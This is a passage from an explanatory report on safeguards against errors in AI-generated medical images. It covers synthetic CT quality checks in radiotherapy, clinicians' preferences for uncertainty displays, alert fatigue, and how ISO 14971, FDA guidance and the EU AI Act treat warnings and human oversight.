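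The largest gap in the evidence is how clinicians would behave when working with these safeguards. The breast screening study combined the AI's decisions with readings that radiologists had made years earlier, when they saw every examination and had no AI. In the new system, they would know that they were seeing only the mammograms the AI could not decide on. They might read more carefully or recall more women to be safe. These mammograms would also include a larger share of dense breasts, which are harder to read, so reading time may not fall by the same 38% as the number of examinations.

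A safeguard on generated images could lead to similar changes. Radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, may stop looking for obvious faults once software determines when a scan is complete. They may also start to override the software if it often prolongs scans on busy days. Testing the safeguard in a simulation without staff would not reveal either habit.

A hospital could answer some of these questions without risk by running a safeguard silently. For an adaptive MRI scan, it would collect the usual amount of data from every patient and record where the software would have stopped. Comparing the shortened scan with the complete one would show how well the stopping rule works with the hospital's own scanners and patients, and whether it gets worse over time. Measuring how the safeguard changes staff behaviour would still require a trial in which it actually ends scans or withholds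 images.

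## What clinics do and what clinicians ask for

Some radiotherapy clinics already plan treatment on synthetic CTs, so they need a way to detect bad ones. The University Hospital Zurich uses an automatic check that recalculates the radiation dose without the synthetic CT and tests for a large difference between the two doses. The check does not rely on the model's own uncertainty.

### A second dose calculation in Zurich

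Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello (2025) describe the procedure in *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography*. Commercial software from Siemens converts an MRI sequence of about four minutes into a synthetic CT of the brain or pelvis, and staff plan the treatment on it. A script then copies the approved plan, keeps the beams exactly as they are and recalculates the dose as if the patient's whole body were water. It then works out

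difference = (mean target dose in water − mean target dose on the synthetic CT) / prescribed dose

For example, if the prescribed dose is 60 gray and the mean target dose is 60.0 gray on the synthetic CT and 61.2 gray in water, the difference is +2%. The difference is normally positive because bone absorbs more radiation than water does, so leaving out the bone raises the calculated dose. The hospital accepts differences from −1% to +4%. A plan outside those limits goes through two further steps.

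| Step | What replaces the synthetic CT | Accepted difference in mean target dose | If the plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every patient | Water throughout the body | −1% to +4% | Step 2 for the pelvis, step 3 for the brain |
| 2. Pelvis only | Air, fat, bone and soft tissue, each with a fixed density | −2% to +2% | Step 3 |
| 3. Last resort | A real planning CT | No fixed limit | |

The limits determine the next step, so nobody has to interpret an uncertainty map. Staff still have to outline the four tissues by hand on the MRI at step 2. The researchers call the water check swift and the tissue check time-consuming, but they give no times for either in their main text. Staff skip step 2 for brain patients because air and bone are too hard to tell apart on the hospital's MRI sequences.

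The researchers based the limits on the largest deviations in 30 earlier patients and then tried the procedure on 30 new ones. Each group had equal numbers of patients treated in the brain, the male pelvis and the female pelvis. No patient exceeded 4% on the water check or 2% on the tissue check. The hospital treated all 30 new patients with plans calculated on their synthetic CTs and also took a real CT of each for comparison.

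These results suggest that the procedure rarely stops a good plan. None of the 60 patients had a synthetic CT that failed, so the results do not show how often the procedure would stop a bad plan. The failure rate is also uncertain, because a true rate of almost 10% would still produce no failures in 30 patients about one time in twenty.

The water check can only find large errors. For a patient whose correct synthetic CT would give a difference of +2%, a faulty one would fail only if it made the calculated target dose more than 2% too low or more than 3% too high (as a share of the prescribed dose). Nella and colleagues cite 2% as the limit for clinical use, so the check could pass some errors that matter. They therefore recommend the tissue check for any pelvic plan that fails the water check, and once a month to test the software.

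A mean can also hide a local error. In one brain patient with a target in the sinuses, the mean target dose agreed to within about 1% between the synthetic and the real CT, but the near-maximum dose to a sensitive organ differed by more than 3%. The organ did not receive too much radiation, but the researchers say the case needs further investigation. Synthetic CT is also known to be less accurate in the sinuses.

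The main advantage of a second calculation is that it does not depend on what the model learned. If every version of a model fills a sinus with bone, their agreement makes the image look reliable, but the error does not affect the water calculation. The second calculation also computes the target dose directly, whereas Quintero and colleagues found almost no relationship between model uncertainty and dose error in the target. But both calculations use the body outline from the MRI, so a mistake in that outline could affect both.

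Other clinics have developed independent checks. *A Review of the Australian MRI Linac Program* describes one that measures the radiation leaving the patient's body during treatment, and another that assigns fixed densities to tissues, as in Zurich. Two Australian trials of MRI-only planning for prostate radiotherapy have used the fixed-density method for more than 200 patients.

Radiotherapy may be ahead of diagnostic imaging here because its clinics already checked each patient's plan. Swiss guidelines recommend an independent calculation of the machine's output before any intensity-modulated treatment, with a tolerance of 3% to 5%. A diagnostic MRI scan has no single quantity comparable to radiation dose that software can check with a second calculation.

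### Visual checks and excluded patients

The Zurich hospital also excludes patients whose synthetic CT is likely to be wrong. For example, if surgery has left an opening in a patient's skull, the software draws a closed skull. This hallucination is predictable, so the hospital does not need an uncertainty estimate to avoid it. The hospital also excluded patients with hip implants from the study.

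For everyone else, staff look at the synthetic CT while the patient is still in the scanner. The software produces it while other MRI sequences are running, so if staff see a fault, they can repeat the four-minute sequence at the end. The dose check cannot run this early because it needs a finished treatment plan. If a plan fails the check and the hospital has no real CT, the patient may have to come back for one.

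In *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy*, Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University show how many artifacts synthetic CTs can contain. They examined 25 synthetic CTs of the brain made with older Siemens software. The software matches the patient to an atlas of normal anatomy instead of using deep learning, so its error rates may not apply to newer products. The hospital planned the actual treatments on real CTs.

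In 16 of the 25 cases, the software assigned the wrong density where bone, air and soft tissue meet. In some, it filled air cavities with bone, and in others it gave the skull too low a density. Five patients had had earlier surgery, and in two of them the software showed a surgical mesh as bone and the bone beside it as air. In another case, staff had placed a receiver coil badly. The MRI looked acceptable, but parts of the skin and skull appeared as air in the synthetic CT, so anyone checking only the MRI would have missed the problem.

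Lee and colleagues recommend that a qualified medical physicist review every synthetic CT. This seems reasonable for gross faults like these, which an expert can recognise without a reference image. A review is less likely to reveal a skull that looks normal but is slightly too dense, and a dose calculation could help in that case.

### Uncertainty in current products

Neither hospital mentions an uncertainty estimate from its synthetic CT software. Nella and colleagues say that methods for checking such software are still under development and that hospitals design their own checks because no agreed guidelines exist. Other synthetic CT products may provide an estimate. The practice of these two hospitals is also not evidence of what makers of accelerated MRI products show their users.

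In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation*, Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024) suggest that clinics do not save more time with commercial contouring software partly because it lacks uncertainty information for individual patients. Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* that uncertainty maps were still not part of clinical workflows.

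One exception is Bangladesh Medical University, which uses a system that outlines organs in the chest and can display its uncertainty. Radiation oncologists approve every contour before treatment. According to *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), the uncertainty view was on in 88% of AI-assisted cases. This suggests that clinicians will look at uncertainty when it is easily available, but it isn't evidence that doing so improved their contours.

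### Red and green rather than percentages

Huet-Dastarac and colleagues asked radiation oncologists and radiation therapists at three Dutch hospitals and one Belgian hospital what kind of display they wanted. All four hospitals already used AI contours. The paper's text lists 16 participants (ten oncologists and six therapists), but a table lists nine therapists.

Most participants had used AI contours for at least a year but were unfamiliar with uncertainty estimates. After the researchers explained the idea, everyone agreed that it would help. They then rated ten possible displays from 0 to 5. The table gives the average scores for six of them. A higher training score means that a display requires less training.

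| Display | Overall | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Contour coloured green where the AI is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 | 3.53 |
| One red or green light for the whole organ | 3.23 | 3.73 |
| Contour coloured by degree of uncertainty | 3.20 | 2.67 |
| Shaded uncertainty map of the contour and its surroundings | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| One percentage for each image slice | 1.77 | 2.23 |
| One percentage for the whole organ | 1.73 | 2.17 |

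The participants therefore wanted an alert that also showed them where to look. Many said they had a "binary mind" and that a percentage left too much room for interpretation. Discussions in several hospitals ended with the same proposal, that the software first show a red or green light for each organ and then, if the light is red, mark the uncertain parts of the contour.

Some participants also wanted the light to account for the radiation dose. It could then stay green if the AI's output is uncertain in part of an organ that will receive hardly any radiation. Some thought showing the dose alongside the uncertainty was too much information, while others thought it could help them skip errors that hardly affect the dose, especially when they must adapt a plan quickly during treatment. A display that added dose lines to a light for each slice scored only 1.79.

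These preferences are closer to automatic action than they appear. Participants expected a green light for a whole organ to save more time than one for each slice, because they would not have to go through every slice. Whoever sets the threshold then decides which organs get a careful review. Participants seemed aware of this, because they wanted a consensus on the threshold before using such a tool. Most also liked the idea of the software offering an alternative contour, but thought it should ideally pick the better contour itself.

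The participants rated sketches of displays they had not used on patients. Some discussed their answers, and some gave only scores of 0 or 5. The study is good evidence that percentages are unpopular, but it can't show whether a green light would lead clinicians to overlook errors. In the spinal tuberculosis experiment by Duan and colleagues, about one in ten outlines that passed because of low uncertainty was unreliable, and a green light would have hidden the problem.

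Doctors who interpret scans also want software to show when it is uncertain. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, including five radiologists. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". The physicians thought AI would be most valuable in diagnostic grey zones, which is also where they trusted it least.

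The complaint was about diagnostic AI, but it also applies to image generation, because a reconstruction model normally produces an image no matter how little information the measurements contain about the patient. Either a warning or an automatic block would address the complaint, so it is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

### When clinicians use the maps

Two studies of tumour contours suggest that an uncertainty map can match clinicians' judgement without improving their work. In *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation*, Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues (2024) used Monte Carlo dropout to map the uncertainty of AI contours on CT scans and compared the maps with a radiation oncologist's opinion. The maps showed where the AI had drawn the tumour too large or too small. A scan's average uncertainty also correlated strongly with the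 oncologist's opinion, even though the model was overconfident.

The researchers propose using this average to tell clinicians which contours need a separate visual check. That could help a busy clinic put the difficult cases first. However, agreement with an oncologist is a limited test of a safety tool. The most valuable warning would be about an error the oncologist had not suspected, and the map adds little if it only highlights tumours that an oncologist would find difficult anyway.

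In the rectal cancer study by Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, six clinicians edited contours for ten patients in two sessions, with and without uncertainty maps. The researchers simulated the contours and maps from the differences between several clinicians' outlines. The maps made no clear difference to how long the clinicians took or how much they changed the contours.

Both measures fell significantly from the first session to the second, which the researchers attribute to practice. This makes it more likely that practice also explains some of the benefit in the prostate experiment by Rogowski and colleagues, where the oncologists always used the map second.

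Everyone in the Dutch and Belgian interviews expected uncertainty estimates to help, but the clinicians in the rectal cancer study had little trust in the maps and mostly used them to confirm decisions they had already made. Workload, mood and memory influenced their edits more than the maps did. The contours were already good, so there was little to improve, and a map might be more useful when the AI has made a serious mistake. Even so, the findings suggest that a display shouldn't be chosen just because clinicians say they would like it.

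Another project, described in a conference abstract from ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, tries to make the maps easier to act on. Researchers in Groningen used MRI scans of prostate cancer patients and divided each uncertainty map into regions that clinicians should correct and regions they can leave alone. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study of display preferences, and the design is close to what participants in that study requested. The project assesses the effect on contour accuracy and radiation dose, which is more informative than another survey of preferences. The main risk is that the model is confident but wrong in a region that clinicians have been told to leave alone.

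### Alert fatigue

Clinicians may prefer simple alerts, but hospitals have long had trouble getting them to respond to alerts. When there are too many alerts or too few are relevant, people stop paying proper attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from software that warns doctors about prescriptions.

*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined the results of 16 articles and found that doctors overrode 90% of warnings about dangerous drug combinations. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found a lower average of 79.8% in their preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

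If radiologists ignored 90% of image warnings, right or wrong, they would act on fewer than two of the 18 true flags in the earlier example, and showing the warnings would achieve very little. But a high override rate does not prove that doctors are tired of alerts or making mistakes. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

The override rate alone is hard to interpret. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times (about 60%), but in 283 of those cases they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement. The equivalent response to a warning about a doubtful scan would be to repeat the scan, which is often what the warning should achieve.

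The other example is an alert about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had used such a drug before, but only about 4% (37 of 949, inferred from the reported figures) when the patient had not. Doctors were therefore not ignoring the alerts indiscriminately. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again, whether or not that was safe.

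Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that researchers rarely define what they are measuring. Of 22 systematic reviews, only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which was just the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

It is therefore unclear how far the override rates apply to imaging. A prescriber can often judge an alert from the patient's history, as with the painkillers, but a radiologist often has no similar way to check a warning about a generated image. Some radiologists might order a repeat scan after every warning, while others might learn to ignore the warnings.

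The timing of a warning probably matters in imaging too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Radiologists could similarly dismiss a warning that appears when they open a scan. Warning the radiographer while the patient is still in the scanner might work better, because the radiographer is then trying to get a usable image.

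To detect alert fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital that introduces image warnings could record how often staff repeat the scan or consult another sequence after a warning, and check a sample of cases to see whether they made the right decision. Counting responses alone would not be enough, because staff would also have good reason to dismiss more warnings if a software update produced more false alarms.

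## What medical device rules say about warnings and built-in protection

Manufacturers cannot choose freely between warning clinicians about doubtful images and building protection into the product. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, ranks such measures by priority, and the EU's law on AI has a similar ranking. These rules cover medical devices or AI in general, so applying them to AI-generated images takes some interpretation.

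### Design first, warnings last

Manufacturers following ISO 14971 first try to make the design itself safer. If a risk remains, they add protective measures to the device or its manufacturing process. Last, they provide information for safety, such as warnings and instructions, and training where users need it. The table applies this order to a model that reconstructs accelerated MRI scans.

| Priority | Type of measure | Example | What has to go right |
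|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safer design | The scanner does not allow more than threefold acceleration | The extra data prevent the error |
| 2 | Protective measure | The scanner automatically repeats a scan with high uncertainty | The uncertainty estimate detects the error |
| 3 | Information for safety | The radiologist sees an uncertainty map beside the image | The estimate detects the error and the radiologist acts on it |

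Lowering the acceleration limit makes the scanner collect more data from every patient, which can prevent errors that no uncertainty estimate would have found. An uncertainty map ranks below an automatic rescan because it also depends on how the radiologist responds.

The order still allows manufacturers to show uncertainty to clinicians. They can combine measures, and they have to tell users about significant risks that remain. But they should not rely on a warning where a practicable design change or safeguard would reduce the risk. They also have to check whether a protective measure creates new risks, such as delayed stroke treatment because of a rescan.

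A safer design can also add more scanner time than a safeguard. Going from fourfold to threefold acceleration makes every scan a third longer, which for 1,000 patients adds as much time as 333 extra fourfold scans. Automatic rescanning in the earlier example added only 116. But if each repeat had to be a full, unaccelerated scan, the 116 repeats would take as long as 464 fourfold scans, and threefold scans for everyone would add less time.

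The line between protection and information is not always clear. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar order but includes alarms among the protective measures. An alarm that prompts the radiographer to repeat a scan while the patient is still on the table could therefore count as protection. A caution in the manual is only information, and an uncertainty map that nobody has to respond to is probably closer to that.

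ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that their risk control measures work. They can test much of a rescan rule on stored scans, but testing an uncertainty map requires radiologists.

### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, two guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are relevant, though neither is legally binding. One is a January 2025 draft on medical devices that contain AI. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the draft covers managing such devices throughout their life, including their user interface and risks. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that it also covers what manufacturers should submit when they apply to market a device. The draft's scope therefore includes both an uncertainty display, which is part of the user interface, and a safeguard against hallucinations.

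The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version of the draft guidance on its B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed during the fiscal year, which ended in September 2026. In June, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) still called the document a draft. The paper argues that the document helps make managing hallucinations a continuing obligation after a product goes on sale. "Obligation" is too strong for a non-binding draft, but someone does have to keep checking a safeguard's threshold, because a scanner upgrade can make it wrong.

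The other document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final. It gives more specific advice on uncertainty and automation bias, but for a different kind of software. It explains which programs that advise health professionals fall outside device regulation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a full transcript, shows that the current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

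A program must meet four criteria to fall outside device regulation, and any program that processes or analyses a medical image fails the first. The FDA counts image enhancement as processing, so software that reconstructs, denoises or converts scans remains a medical device. Software that calculates an uncertainty map from the image is probably one too, even if a company sells the map separately as advice.

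The fourth criterion is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. To make this possible, the FDA recommends that the software show relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests prioritizing what matters most for the decision and making further detail available as appropriate. The two-step red or green light that Dutch and Belgian clinicians wanted would fit this advice well.

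The FDA's definition of automation bias covers errors of commission and omission. The agency considers the problem worse when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to weigh other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion. According to National Law Review, the FDA added language on urgency and automation to this criterion in 2026.

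The reasoning behind these recommendations is relevant to reconstruction software, although they do not bind its makers. A radiologist can hardly review the basis for a generated image, because nobody can read anatomy directly from k-space. In an emergency, the radiologist also has less time to check a warning against other evidence, but a rescan is more harmful too. A conservative acceleration limit for emergency scans would avoid some of this conflict, if the patient can tolerate the slightly longer scan.

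### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Under the Act, the company that develops the system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, is the "deployer".

*Article 9* of the amended text, published by the European Commission, lists measures in nearly the same order as ISO 14971. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", add control measures where appropriate for risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information. They must provide this information in every case, so even a very good safeguard does not excuse a manufacturer from explaining the product's limits.

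Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, much as Huang and colleagues did with their virtual staining check.

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include the system's expected accuracy, circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. For accelerated MRI, the instructions might warn that the model is less reliable for patients with metal implants or at high acceleration. Article 13 does not explicitly require an uncertainty estimate for each image, but if the product can produce one, the instructions should probably explain how to read it.

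*Article 14* requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular situation
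- stop the system safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

### When the EU rules will apply

Articles 9, 13 and 14 do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from August 2027, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Since scanners stay in use for many years, hospitals could be using exempt products well into the 2030s. However, exempt systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect some public hospitals.

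The same regulation narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI built into a larger product is high-risk. The component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and software that only improves performance or efficiency does not count. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger health, which should include most reconstruction models. Without that provision, a reconstruction model that makes a scanner faster might fall outside the definition, while the safeguard that checks its images falls inside it. Software that is a medical device in its own right can be high-risk without being a safety component.

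The rules may change again before 2028. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical technology into the device laws, but that the Council, which represents national governments, kept both sets of rules. The Commission can now limit specific AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection.

A separate revision of the device laws could go further. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make those laws the main framework for AI medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. If the revision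 passes in this form, the oversight duty in Article 14 may apply to manufacturers only through device law, or with different wording.

### Does an ignored warning count as oversight?

Suppose a manufacturer relies on a warning beside each doubtful scan to meet its oversight duty, but radiologists dismiss most of the warnings. On a narrow reading of Article 14, the manufacturer has complied. The product must enable people to interpret and override its output and to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the article does not require them to do these things well or to overcome the bias. If the radiologists dismiss warnings because they are overworked, the hospital could change their workload or require a second opinion.

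A broader reading gives more weight to the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", with the aim of preventing or minimising risks. A warning that radiologists predictably ignore does not achieve this. Article 9 supports the broader reading because manufacturers have to consider users' likely knowledge and where they work, which can foreseeably be a busy reading room with frequent false alarms. The remaining risk also has to be acceptable.

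The broader reading is more convincing when the warning is the only protection against a serious error. If any visible warning were enough, Article 14 would add little to the information that manufacturers already have to provide under Article 13. But a duty about awareness could be hard to enforce, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses. The paper also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Being aware of the bias also does not make a realistic false lesion easier to spot.

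Even on the broader reading, a high dismissal rate alone would not show that oversight had failed, because most of the warnings may be false alarms. A regulator would need to know how many of the true warnings led to a rescan or another suitable check. A manufacturer could measure this before launch by showing radiologists the warnings on scans whose errors are known.

### Can clinicians oversee a silent safeguard?

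A safeguard that repeats doubtful scans without telling the radiologist may leave them too little information to oversee it. Article 14 requires that the people responsible can notice unexpected behaviour and reject the output in any particular situation. A radiologist who does not know that a scan barely passed cannot take this into account. They also would not notice if a software update made the safeguard pass almost every scan.

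However, Article 14 does not require the overseer to be the radiologist reading the scan. A hospital could have a medical physicist review uncertainty scores and repeat rates every week, while the radiographer watches the scan and can stop an unnecessary repeat. The radiologist could still reject any image and request a conventional scan. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for medical images, which suggests that a person does not have to check every decision the safeguard makes.

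Weekly reviews can reveal a faulty safeguard, but too late for a patient whose bad scan has already passed. A safeguard would satisfy both readings better if it recorded every score and decision and let the radiologist open the uncertainty map when a finding seemed doubtful. The map would not have to appear beside every image, but the radiologist would have to know it exists and be able to open it quickly. Otherwise the map could go as unchecked as the synthetic CTs that Barbano and colleagues describe.

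Article 14 also requires that people can override the system, which would be hard to reconcile with a safeguard that blocks images and allows no override. If a safeguard blocks the only scan of a patient with a suspected stroke, the doctor may reasonably decide that a doubtful image is better than none. The doctor would need to know why the safeguard blocked the image and which part is uncertain, so even a mostly automatic system needs some way to display uncertainty in these cases.
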